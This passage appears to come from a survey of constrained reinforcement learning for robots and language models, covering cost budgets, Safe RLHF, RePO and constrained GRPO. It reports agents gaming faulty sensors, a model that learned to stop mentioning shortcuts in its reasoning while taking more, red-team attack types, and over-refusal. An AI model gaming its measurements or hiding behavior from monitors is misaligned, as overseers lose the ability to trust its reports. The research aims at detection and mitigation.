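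Learning the cost from people would not help in the park if they saw only the bumper's record. But a separate cost makes the fault easier to find, because an inspector can compare the zero recorded collisions with an independent count.

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests whether a cost can repair a faulty reward. A simulated cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of them dirty. It can carry dirt to a bin, one unit at a time, or hide it under a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so hiding dirt raises the count as much as removing it. An agent trained on the sensor's count, with some guidance toward the dirt, hid two units and delivered none to the bin. Osei then trained another agent with a penalty of 2 for each unit it hid and for any unit it was still carrying when the episode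 ended. This agent hid nothing and delivered two of the four units.

The cost in this environment measures the sensor's error exactly. Dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's possession, so

$$\text{rise in the sensor's count} = \text{units delivered} + \text{cost}.$$

If a hard limit kept the cost of every episode at or below $K$, the number of units delivered would always be at least the rise in the count minus $K$. A robot that never touches any dirt would also satisfy this bound, since both the units delivered and the rise in the count would be zero, so the limit doesn't ensure that the robot cleans anything.

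The experiment gives the reply limited support. It used one layout and a fixed penalty instead of a budget, and the penalized agent also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which supplied half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the agent's deliveries fell back toward the unpenalized agent's level. The penalty alone therefore doesn't seem to have taught the robot to clean. Osei also says the final policy abandons no dirt, but the paper's figures show a cost of 1 with nothing hidden, so the robot must have finished the episode still carrying a unit.

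The critics can also point out that Osei knew about both exploits before writing the cost. If the robot could also cover the sensor with a rug, it might raise the count without incurring any cost, and the equation would no longer hold.

Constraints can also limit how far an agent exploits a learned reward, but someone has to know where to set the limit. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes a version of this for language models. Researchers first train agents on the learned reward and compare their scores with those from a separate "gold" model. They use the comparison to set a cautious target for the learned reward, then train a new agent only up to that target. The constraint relies on the gold model being a better measure than the learned reward.

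### Small errors in a learned cost

A cost model can be accurate on average and still fail under optimization, because optimization can favor behavior whose cost the model underestimates. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, study this effect in a procedure that selects among a language model's answers without training the language model. The procedure samples $N$ answers, discards those that a learned safety model rejects, and returns the one of the rest that a reward model scores highest. They call it "safety hacking" when the returned answer passes the safety model but is unsafe.

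Suppose a share $\epsilon$ of sampled answers is unsafe but gets past the filter, and the reward model scores all of these above every safe answer. The procedure then returns an unsafe answer whenever the sample contains one:

$$\Pr(\text{unsafe answer returned}) = 1 - (1-\epsilon)^N .$$

With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the probability that a search finds at least one of the filter's errors is 1% for a single answer, 63% for 100 answers and 99% for 500, even though the filter's error rate is the same in all three cases.

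Choosing the accepted answer with the highest reward-model score can make unsafe answers more common, even if the reward model doesn't favor every unsafe answer. In a toy simulation, 39% of answers were safe and accepted, 1% were unsafe and accepted, and the filter rejected the rest. The unsafe answers had a lower true reward, but the reward model's errors were five times as large for them, so a few got very high scores. The unsafe share of returned answers rose from 2.3% with one sample to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the accepted answers did not produce this rise.

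The effect was smaller with a real language model. Wachi and colleagues sampled 256 answers to each of 714 harmful prompts from a 7-billion-parameter model. They filtered the answers with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, and treated the labels from a second classifier, from the HarmBench benchmark, as the ground truth. With one reward model, the safety-hacking rate rose from 9.1% at $N = 1$ to 13.4% at $N = 256$. With another, it fell to 6.8%. The answers and the filter were the same, so the difference came entirely from how the two reward models ranked safe answers against unsafe ones. Since the HarmBench classifier also makes mistakes, these rates measure disagreement between two imperfect classifiers.

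Limiting how strongly the procedure favors high-scoring answers caps this amplification, but it cannot remove unsafe answers that the filter has already accepted. With the second reward model, the limited procedure did worse than plain selection (a rate of 8.7% versus 6.8%).

Constrained reinforcement learning also searches for high reward among behaviors with low recorded cost, so the same mechanism could operate during training. Wachi and colleagues suspect that adaptive searches, which use earlier scores to decide what to try next, could amplify errors more than independent sampling does. Their theory doesn't cover such searches, and they didn't test any.

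Cost models can also mistake harmless behavior for harmful behavior. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) criticizes an earlier cost model that learned from comparisons between answers. Even when both answers are harmless, the comparison forces the model to give one of them a higher cost. The paper shows two safe answers that the earlier model scored at 0.80 and 0.70 and classified as unsafe. Such false alarms push the agent away from acceptable behavior and make its recorded cost a less reliable measure of harm, even though the agent isn't gaming the signal.

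Researchers can check a cost model directly when the true cost is available. *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination* (2026) compares predicted and actual cost throughout the first million steps of training on simulated robots. In one task with a four-legged robot, the cost was zero until about step 400,000. The model's predicted cost was also zero until then and rose when the actual costs began. This is a good result, but it compares averages over batches of training data, which can look accurate even if the model badly underestimates the cost of a few high-reward episodes, which training will favor.

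### A vision-language safety signal

Driving simulators usually record a cost only when a collision happens, but a model that understands images might recognize danger earlier. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tested this with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a written description. They modified PPO-Lagrangian to give a small bonus reward for images that matched descriptions of good driving, and to include the average match with descriptions of danger in the update of $\lambda$.

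The final policies were compared with ordinary PPO-Lagrangian at three levels of MetaDrive, a driving simulator. The cost budget was 25, and episodes with a cost above 100 counted as catastrophes.

| Level | Training runs per method | Catastrophes, PPO-Lagrangian | Catastrophes, with CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3 | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 5 | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 10 | 31.6% | 19.4% |

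The improvement on the Hard level may come partly from cars that did less. With CLIP, 28.6% of Hard episodes had no cost and a return below 20, compared with 5.2% without it. Chance could also explain part of the difference, since two sets of runs with the same settings differed by 8.2 percentage points on this level.

CLIP's danger score had almost no effect on $\lambda$. On a racetrack simulator, it changed the effective budget by only about 0.001. Averaging the score over many episodes also removed all timing information, so even a perfect predictor of collisions could not have given advance warning this way. Tetteh and Fleming also checked whether CLIP's scores on the racetrack rose during the 1 to 40 steps before a collision. In all 96 comparisons, the scores tended to be lower before a collision than at other times.

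The racetrack results also show that a low cost can be misleading. None of the policies completed any of the track's seven stages in 1,000 test episodes. Across six methods, average cost correlated with distance traveled at 0.98, so the policies with the lowest costs were mostly the ones that moved least. This failure was hard to see in the training logs because the logged return included the CLIP bonus. One method had a logged return of 31.8 late in training, but an average of only 0.06 came from the task itself.

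The simulator's own cost defined the constraint, so this test doesn't show whether an agent would learn to exploit CLIP's mistakes if CLIP supplied the cost. The results still suggest that CLIP would be a poor source of early warnings.

### Where direct evidence is thin

A direct test, which none of the experiments above performs, would train agents under a budget with a deliberately faulty cost signal and count the true harm separately. Researchers could then vary the fault and see whether longer training increased the unrecorded harm.

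Li and colleagues' work on learning costs from comparisons comes closest to testing whether agents game the cost signal. Their agents exceeded the true limit under a standard learned cost, but Li and colleagues did not test whether the agents sought out behavior whose cost the learned model estimated incorrectly.

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) addresses policies that meet their constraints in training but may break them when the system responds differently to actions. Worn parts or uncalibrated sensors can cause such a change in a robot, and the paper's method prepares for it. Unlike violations hidden by gaming, the resulting violations would still be recorded by a correct cost signal.

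### A penalty on written reasoning

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training accident in a larger system at Google. A penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well, so the model could reduce the penalty either by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less.

*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), on a model trained with a penalty on its reasoning. Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without the penalty, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which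 suggests that the penalty caused the drop in mentions.

If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. Unmentioned shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while mentioned ones fell only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a 61% improvement while the behavior got worse.

The run was small and not part of any production model. It used a penalty, with no budget or adjustable multiplier. A budget would have removed the pressure once mentions fell below the limit, so a generous one might have done less damage. A budget close to zero would probably have had much the same effect as the penalty, but Google tested neither. Dragan and Popa cite the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

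### Checks on a policy that appears to comply

The most useful check is a measure of harm that plays no part in training. The delivery robot's operator could ask people to review video from a random sample of trips. If the robot always drives through the park, 36 reviewed trips have a 95% chance of including at least one collision. A single collision missing from the bumper's record proves that the bumper misses some. Showing that the true collision rate is within the budget takes 149 reviewed trips without a collision, the same number needed to approve a new route.

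The measure is useful only while it stays out of training. If the operator adds the reviewers' findings to the cost, the robot may learn to have its collisions off camera. Fixing the cost is still worthwhile, but the repaired signal needs a new independent check. For harm that comes later or happens to other people, the check also needs data from beyond the episode and the robot, such as injury reports from the streets it uses.

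A second check is to audit episodes that combine low recorded cost with unusually high reward, because optimization favors errors that produce this combination. Suppose the bumper records half of the park collisions, so the robot drives through the park on a third of its trips. Reviewers need to watch about 224 randomly chosen trips to have a 95% chance of seeing an unrecorded collision, but only about 72 if they limit themselves to trips with a reward of 12 and no recorded cost. Auditors should also check distance traveled and tasks completed when both cost and reward are low, since the agent may be doing nothing.

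A multiplier that drops to zero is also worth checking. It may mean that the budget is loose, that the agent is inactive, or that the sensor is missing the harm. *IR³* (2026) compares the multiplier to a thermostat in a method that limits measured reward hacking in language models. Like a thermostat with a faulty thermometer, the multiplier can ease off when the measurement is wrong. If the return rises sharply as the recorded cost falls, unrecorded harm becomes a more likely explanation, although an agent that is still learning can improve both without gaming the cost signal.

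A positive multiplier doesn't rule out gaming. When the bumper records only half of the collisions in the park, $\lambda$ stays near 200 and the average recorded cost is on budget, so the operator would need the video to find the unrecorded collisions.

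## Constrained training of language models

Constrained training of a language model usually relies on a cost model trained on people's judgments of harm, because no sensor can detect a chatbot's harmful answers the way a bumper detects some of a robot's collisions. Researchers mostly use the same training methods as for simulated robots. The new difficulties come from the cost model's mistakes and from averaging its scores over very different prompts.

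### Prompts as states, answers as actions

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the model is the policy. Each chosen token is added to the end of the text, so the current state and action fully determine the next state. Researchers can also treat the whole answer as one action, which makes each episode a single decision, like one of the delivery robot's trips.

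The reward usually comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Constrained versions add a cost model $C$ for harm next to the reward model $R$ for helpfulness. For prompts $x$ and answers $y$, the problem is to

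$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}[R(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le d .$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage of training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty for moving away from it. Without that penalty, the model can start producing odd text that the reward model overrates. Both averages are over prompts and answers.

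### Safe RLHF

Most later work builds on the method that Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Safe RLHF*. Their example is a user who asks how to become a serial killer. A refusal is safe but unhelpful, and a thorough, well-organized answer is helpful but dangerous. An annotator who can give only one overall preference has to settle that conflict alone. Safe RLHF separates the two questions:

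1. Crowdworkers label each answer harmful or harmless. An answer is harmless only if it poses no risk in any of 14 categories, such as privacy violation and self-harm.
2. They compare answers to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness.
3. A reward model learns from the helpfulness comparisons, and a cost model learns from the harm comparisons and labels.
4. PPO-Lagrangian trains the language model on both scores.
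5. Before the next round, researchers look for prompts that still produce harmful answers, a practice called red-teaming, and add them to the data.

Annotators agreed with each other more often when they judged helpfulness and safety separately. Their agreement rate was 69.0% on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% on a single overall preference.

With $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the reward model minimizes the average of

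$$-\log \sigma\bigl(R(x,y_{\text{better}}) - R(x,y_{\text{worse}})\bigr),$$

which is the Bradley–Terry model in another form. The cost model's loss has two more terms:

$$-\log \sigma\bigl(C(x,y_1) - C(x,y_2)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(s_1 C(x,y_1)\bigr) - \log\sigma\bigl(s_2 C(x,y_2)\bigr).$$

Here $y_1$ is the more harmful answer of the pair, and $s$ is $+1$ for an answer labeled harmful and $-1$ for one labeled harmless. The extra terms push the costs of harmful answers above zero and those of harmless answers below it. For example, a harmless answer adds 0.13 to the loss if its cost is −2 and 2.13 if its cost is 2. These terms are needed because a budget requires a boundary between harmless and harmful answers, and comparisons alone would only rank them.

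The multiplier follows a variant of the standard update:

$$\ln \lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,(\hat J_C - d),$$

where $\hat J_C$ is a moving average of recent costs. The multiplier always stays positive, but it reacts slowly when it is small. With $\alpha = 0.04$ and an average cost 5 above budget, one update raises $\lambda$ by 22% from 1 but by only 2% from 0.1. The budget was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two, so the average answer then had to be clearly on the safe side.

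Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small model, for three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. In human comparisons, the model's Elo rating, a score calculated from wins and losses as in chess, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. On the usual Elo scale, these gains imply that the final model would win about 89% of comparisons with the original on helpfulness and 80% on harmlessness.

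New data and red-team prompts in each round probably account for part of this improvement, so a comparison with fixed penalties is better evidence of the multiplier's effect. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed weights on the cost, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one goal at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but GPT-4, acting as judge, still preferred Safe RLHF's results.

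*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies nearly the same training procedure as Safe RLHF to models that also take images, and *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Safe RLHF's objective and one of its cost models. That cost model correctly classified 85.8% of test answers as safe or unsafe. Several of the studies below also train or test with Safe RLHF's cost models, so they may share the same mistakes, which makes agreement between them weaker evidence than it seems.

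### When safe answers offset harmful ones

Suppose a model answers 100 prompts. Ninety-nine answers have a cost of −1, and one, perhaps a set of instructions for a weapon, has a cost of 50. The average is

$$\frac{99 \times (-1) + 50}{100} = -0.49,$$

so the model meets a budget of zero. The harmless answers earn credits that cancel the harm, which could not happen if costs were never negative.

Dai and colleagues originally wanted every answer to have a cost of at most zero. They replaced this with a limit on the average cost because reinforcement learning cannot easily guarantee the safety of every possible answer. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) gives the same reason for the relaxation.

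Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call the resulting problem "safety compensation". Their method, RePO, counts only costs above zero:

$$\text{maximize } \mathbb{E}\bigl[R(x,y) - \lambda \max(C(x,y),\,0)\bigr] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) .$$

In the example, the rectified costs average 0.5, so the average still reflects the harmful answer. RePO splits each training batch into harmless answers, which affect the policy only through their reward, and harmful ones, which also receive the penalty. The penalty weight $\lambda$ grows by an amount proportional to the average rectified cost and never falls, so RePO caps it.

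Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which trains for safety and helpfulness one after the other without a separate reinforcement learning stage.

| Starting model | Training | Mean cost | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | None | 6.24 | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Alpaca-7B | Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| Alpaca-7B | SACPO | −8.32 | 80.7% | 59.5% |
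| Alpaca-7B | RePO | −13.85 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 7.51 | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SACPO | 4.12 | 53.7% | 25.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | RePO | −12.43 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The Llama model trained with Safe RLHF has a mean cost far below zero, yet the cost model rates 23% of its answers harmful. RePO has the highest share of safe answers in both groups according to both judges, and its average reward is slightly above the starting model's.

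RePO still doesn't guarantee that every answer is safe. With a finite $\lambda$, and ignoring the KL penalty, training favors a harmful answer with a cost of 2 over the best harmless answer if its reward is more than $2\lambda$ higher.

### Calculating the price before training

Adjusting the multiplier during training is slow and can be unstable. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, show that the KL penalty makes this unnecessary. At any price $\lambda$, the best policy has an exact formula:

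$$\pi_\lambda(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\, C(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Substituting it into the Lagrangian gives the dual function:

$$D(\lambda) = \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x \left[\ln \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \exp\left(\frac{R(x,y) - \lambda\,(C(x,y) - d)}{\beta}\right)\right].$$

This expression depends only on answers from the original model. A designer can therefore sample and score those answers once, find the $\lambda$ that minimizes $D$, and train the language model once with $\lambda$ fixed at that value.

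In the delivery robot example, no fixed Lagrange multiplier made the best mixture of routes the unique optimum until training included a bonus for randomness. A KL penalty toward a policy that takes each route half the time has the same effect.

In theory, then, some fixed weight would also have matched Safe RLHF's constrained optimum. The seven weights that Dai and colleagues tested may not have included it.

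Huang and colleagues state the constraint as a required improvement over the original model. They do so because comparisons show only how answers to the same prompt differ, so a learned score can be shifted up for one prompt and down for another without fitting the data any worse. Measuring improvement cancels these shifts. They sampled 128 answers to each of 1,000 prompts, calculated $\lambda$ for eight required improvements, and trained a model for each. The measured improvements were close to the predicted ones, and the models nearly met their constraints.

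Safe RLHF's cost model was used for both the constraint and this measurement, so the result is better evidence that the calculation works than that the answers are safe. The prediction could also fail for prompts that the original model almost never answers safely, because the sample may not include a safe answer. The constraint is still on an average, so safe answers can still offset harmful ones.

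*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) still adjusts the multipliers but seeks a convergence guarantee for the final policy instead of the average one.

### Training directly on comparisons

Safe RLHF has to train a reward model, a cost model and the language model, which takes a lot of memory and computation. Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids reinforcement learning by training the language model on pairs of answers. For a preferred answer $y_+$ and a rejected one $y_-$, it minimizes

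$$-\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right).$$

This raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the original model.

A constraint can be applied through the preference labels used in training. One of Huang and colleagues' two algorithms ranks answers by $R - \lambda C$ and then applies DPO. Suppose a detailed but dangerous answer has a reward of 4 and a cost of 3, and a cautious one has a reward of 2 and a cost of −2. With $\lambda = 0$, the algorithm labels the dangerous answer as preferred 88% of the time. With $\lambda = 1$, the scores are 1 and 4, and it labels the cautious answer as preferred 95% of the time. Their other algorithm needs no reward or cost model. It trains one model on helpfulness comparisons and another on safety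 comparisons, then scores each answer by how much training changed its probability under each model.

*Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) presents an early method of this type. SafeDPO, a 2025 method, solves a safety-constrained problem with supervised learning, according to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026).

A method that uses less compute can still leave a model over its cost limit. SACPO, which also uses DPO, reduced the Llama model's mean cost only to 4.12, well above zero. On Alpaca-7B, however, GPT-4 rated more of SACPO's answers safe than Safe RLHF's, so how the two methods compare depends on the starting model and the judge.

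### Constrained GRPO

Many recent language models are trained with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which needs no value network. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of answers and measures how many standard deviations each answer's reward is above or below the group average. In *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026) found that adding a multiplier to GRPO in the most obvious way causes problems.

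The obvious way is to compute $\lambda_R R - \lambda_C C$ for each answer and then standardize the result. If rewards in a group have a standard deviation of 10 and costs have one of 0.5, equal weights give the reward 20 times as much influence. Raising $\lambda_C$ also changes the standard deviation by which the method divides. Constrained GRPO therefore standardizes reward and cost separately before combining them:

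$$A_i = \lambda_R\, \frac{R_i - \bar R}{\sigma_R} - \lambda_C\, \frac{C_i - \bar C}{\sigma_C} .$$

The multipliers now have the relative influence that their values suggest.

Girgis and colleagues say that with the obvious method, changing one multiplier also changes the balance between the reward and the other constraints. Within one group, that balance stays the same because the method divides every term by the same number, but it shifts when the algorithm adds up groups whose standard deviations respond differently to the new multiplier.

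Both versions were tested on grade-school math problems, with a reward for short answers and constraints on correctness and two formatting rules. The table shows the share of correct answers. GDPO is another method for training on several goals at once.

| Model size | PPO-Lagrangian | GDPO | Combined first | Standardized first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 60.4% | 62.9% | 64.0% | 71.2% |
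| 3 billion | 64.2% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 80.2% |
| 7 billion | 89.1% | 76.8% | 73.1% | 88.7% |

At the largest size, combining the scores first produced answers that averaged only 120 tokens but were less often correct. With standardizing first, answers averaged 257 tokens and 88.7% were correct. PPO-Lagrangian was slightly more accurate, but it needed a value network and its answers were longer.

These results concern correctness and formatting. Rare harms would be harder to learn from. If 1% of answers break a rule and each group has eight answers, about 92% of groups contain no violation and so provide no signal about cost. Standardizing a graded cost also discards severity, since multiplying every cost in a group by 100 leaves the result unchanged.

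*GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) has since applied constrained GRPO to language-model agents that make clinical decisions.

### High-confidence and almost-sure versions

A measured average cost can also fall within the limit by chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) therefore first trains the model under a pessimistic version of the cost constraint, then tests whether an upper confidence bound on the cost meets the original constraint. In experiments with three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters, the method produced safe models with high probability.

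Even a high-confidence bound on the mean cost does not limit the cost of each answer. In the example with 99 costs of −1 and one of 50, a simple 95% upper bound on the mean is about 0.34, so the model fails the test. With 1,000 answers in the same proportions, the bound falls to about −0.23 and the model passes, although it now gives ten very harmful answers. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* also describes RAD, a 2026 method that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the mean.

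*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, a method meant to keep every answer within a cost budget without retraining the language model. It assigns nonnegative costs to partial answers and tracks the remaining budget, as Sootla and colleagues' method does for robots. While the model writes, a search compares several possible continuations and favors those that score well and stay within budget. A small network can use the language model's internal activations to predict how a partial answer will turn out.

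Ji and colleagues prove that an optimal policy for this problem is safe with probability one, provided that its expected cost is finite when exceeding the budget carries an infinite penalty. In practice, 91.04% of answers were safe with Alpaca-7B and 100% with the model from Safe RLHF's third round. A practical search can fall short of the theorem because it can only choose among the continuations it samples, and a model without safety training may not produce a safe one. The proof also takes the cost function as given, so it doesn't cover harm that the cost function misses.

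### Limiting the reward instead of the harm

A constraint can also prevent over-optimization, in which a reward model's score keeps rising while the answers get worse. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (2023), Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues studied this with GPT-2, a small 2019 model that they trained to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how similar a reply was to a reference reply, and the other whether the two had the same intent, such as informing or asking. As either reward rose, an independent evaluation score first improved and then fell. They call the turning point a proxy point.

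Their most successful version sets each reward's target $\theta_i$ at its proxy point and otherwise stays as close as possible to the original model $\pi_0$:

$$\text{minimize } D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_i(\pi) = \theta_i \ \text{ for every } i .$$

Because the constraints are equalities, a multiplier can become negative and push a reward back down after it passes its target. This version had the highest evaluation score at the end of training, and its performance was more stable than ordinary PPO's when training lasted three times as long. Targets 10% higher or lower gave worse results.

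The targets are hard to find. Moskovitz and colleagues first used ten training runs, then a search that adjusted the targets within a single longer run. Both methods need some access to the true measure of quality. The experiment used an average of other automatic text measures in place of human ratings, so it provides stronger evidence for the mechanism than for whether people would prefer the answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* later adapted the method to a single learned reward model.

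### New prompts, attacks and refusals

Safe RLHF's harm rate of 2.45% comes from human labels, which makes it stronger evidence than a cost model's score. The evaluation set included a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase, so the rate partly reflects resistance to attacks. But the red-teaming targeted earlier versions of the model, and an attacker who adapts to the final version is a harder test. Successful attacks included role-play, requests to describe the positive side of something harmful, and harmful instructions hidden among several others. The cost model distinguished safe from unsafe answers with 95.6% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the next two, after red-teaming began, perhaps because the new prompts were harder to judge. Safe RLHF covered only single-turn conversations, so its evaluation didn't test attacks that build up over several messages.

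In Peng and colleagues' evaluation of Alpaca-7B trained with RePO, the cost model used in training rated 96% of answers safe, while GPT-4 rated 72% safe on a different set of prompts, mostly from other datasets. This suggests that safety carries over only partly to other prompts, though harder prompts, stricter rating by GPT-4 and errors in the cost model could all contribute to the gap.

Constrained GRPO also did worse in unfamiliar conditions. In a driving test, Girgis and colleagues set a target of staying within the drivable area in 99% of scenes. The trained model stayed within the area in 92.8% of real scenes and 83.0% of synthetic scenes that differed from its training data.

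A constraint on average cost can encourage over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests, because unusually cautious answers can offset harmful ones. An answer with a cost of −10, for instance, offsets two with a cost of 5. Safe RLHF's large gain in helpfulness is evidence against blanket refusal. But in Peng and colleagues' tests, models trained with Safe RLHF scored lower on average for helpfulness than the models they started from, by 0.71 for Alpaca-7B and 1.20 for Llama. Average helpfulness is only an indirect measure of over-refusal, because better answers to some prompts can hide needless refusals of others. A direct test would count refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

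### What large developers have disclosed

Researchers describe commercial training as using safety data and combined rewards, but they don't mention a harm budget with an adjustable multiplier. According to Dai and colleagues, reports on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's models disclose using red-team prompts in RLHF. They cite Meta's Llama 2 as an example of combining separate reward models with manually set weights. Girgis and colleagues write that Constitutional AI, Anthropic's training method using AI feedback based on written principles, usually reduces helpfulness and harmlessness to a single reward.

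These descriptions cover work from 2022 and 2023, so they are weak evidence about how developers train current models. They also include no harm budget or cost-model error rate for any commercial system, so outsiders cannot tell how much measured harm a developer accepted. Some company researchers have published constrained methods. Several of Ji's co-authors worked at Huawei, and one of Moskovitz's worked at Google DeepMind, but the experiments described here used small research models, not commercial products.

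## Constraining robots and tool-using agents

A chatbot causes harm mostly through what people do with its answers, while a robot or a software agent can cause it directly. Such agents also have more possible actions than anyone can list. A household robot may receive almost any spoken request, and a program with a web browser and a command line can do nearly anything its accounts allow. A cost constraint can govern an agent like this only if five things hold:

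- Something records the cost at every step.
- The state includes whatever makes an action harmful or harmless.
- Training situations resemble those the agent will meet later.
- After a failure, the episode can start again.
- The harm appears before the episode ends.

A simulator can provide all five for the harms it models, so most published experiments limit either simulated collisions or the use of resources such as web requests. No one has shown that the models behind the real harm described below were trained with budgeted costs.

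### A household robot with a budget

A vision-language-action (VLA) model is a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs a robot's movements. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, trained one in simulated homes under a limit on cost, using a Lagrangian method modeled partly on Safe RLHF. They defined costs for five hazards: getting stuck in corners, hitting objects that have left the robot's view, damaging fragile items near the target, knocking down precariously placed objects, and touching dangerous equipment such as a hot stove. Each violation added 1 to the cost. The limit was 20% of the cost that FLaRe, a method that trains for task success alone, had reached by the end of its training.

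The table shows success rates, with average cost per episode in parentheses.

| Task | Task success only | Fixed penalty | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find an object | 82.2% (12.4) | 75.0% (4.8) | 86.5% (1.9) |
| Pick up an object | 91.2% (7.1) | 91.8% (7.5) | 92.8% (0.4) |
| Find and pick up | 60.5% (43.4) | 45.0% (18.2) | 63.7% (8.1) |

The budget cut total cost across the three tasks by 84%, and the robot completed slightly more tasks. But it still averaged about eight violations per episode on the hardest task.

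The simulator recorded every listed violation, but the costs did not reflect how severe each one was. Zhang and colleagues point out that breaking laboratory glassware can be far worse than dropping a cup at home. They also acknowledge that the many subtle ways a robot can fail are hard to capture with simple cost functions. They ran the pick-up policy on a real two-armed robot and report that it avoided obstacles as it had in simulation, but they give no success rate or cost for that test.

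### Unfamiliar scenes and impossible tasks

The training scenes mattered as much as the training method, because a robot can't learn from the multiplier penalty to avoid situations it never meets in training. When Zhang and colleagues trained robots in simple one-room scenes without the special hazards, the average cost of finding an object rose from 1.9 to 5.0 and success fell from 86.5% to 64.5%.

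They also tested the fully trained robot in scenes with different colors, lighting or materials. When the robot had to find an object, its average cost was between 2.5 and 3.2 in all four versions, above the budget of about 2.3. It no longer met its constraint, but it remained much safer than a robot trained for success alone.

Another test used tasks that the constrained robot could hardly ever complete. Its average cost was 2.2, compared with 71.7 for the robot trained only for success, which kept colliding with things while making no progress. This is good evidence that the constrained robot's caution doesn't depend on knowing how to do the task.

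A test on new hazard types is less convincing. GPT-4 reviewed records of unsafe behavior and suggested five further types, including erratic movement such as spinning on the spot. The cost of erratic movement was 0.24 for the constrained robot and 5.36 for the one trained only for success. But the original five rules already covered at least 95% of the violations in every new category, so the test included few new kinds of violation.

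### Learning the cost of contact

A robot in a real kitchen has no simulator to report each collision, and cameras don't fully replace one. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) explains that an image can show an object's shape but leave it uncertain how heavy the object is, how much friction it has and whether the robot is touching it.

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm in a world model that predicts video. One network uses the predicted images to estimate whether the task is succeeding. Another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The cost of an imagined episode is the average of its 16 highest obstacle-contact probabilities, and the budget is 0.2. *SafeDojo* optimizes the policy with a version of constrained GRPO.

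All the collisions in the training data came from simulation. For each group of four tasks, the networks learned from 1,500 recorded episodes, half of which contained a collision. Before testing on a real arm, the researchers added 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

The simulated tests had two levels, with obstacles near the target object in Level I and farther away but in the arm's path in Level II. Every method was trained only on Level I.

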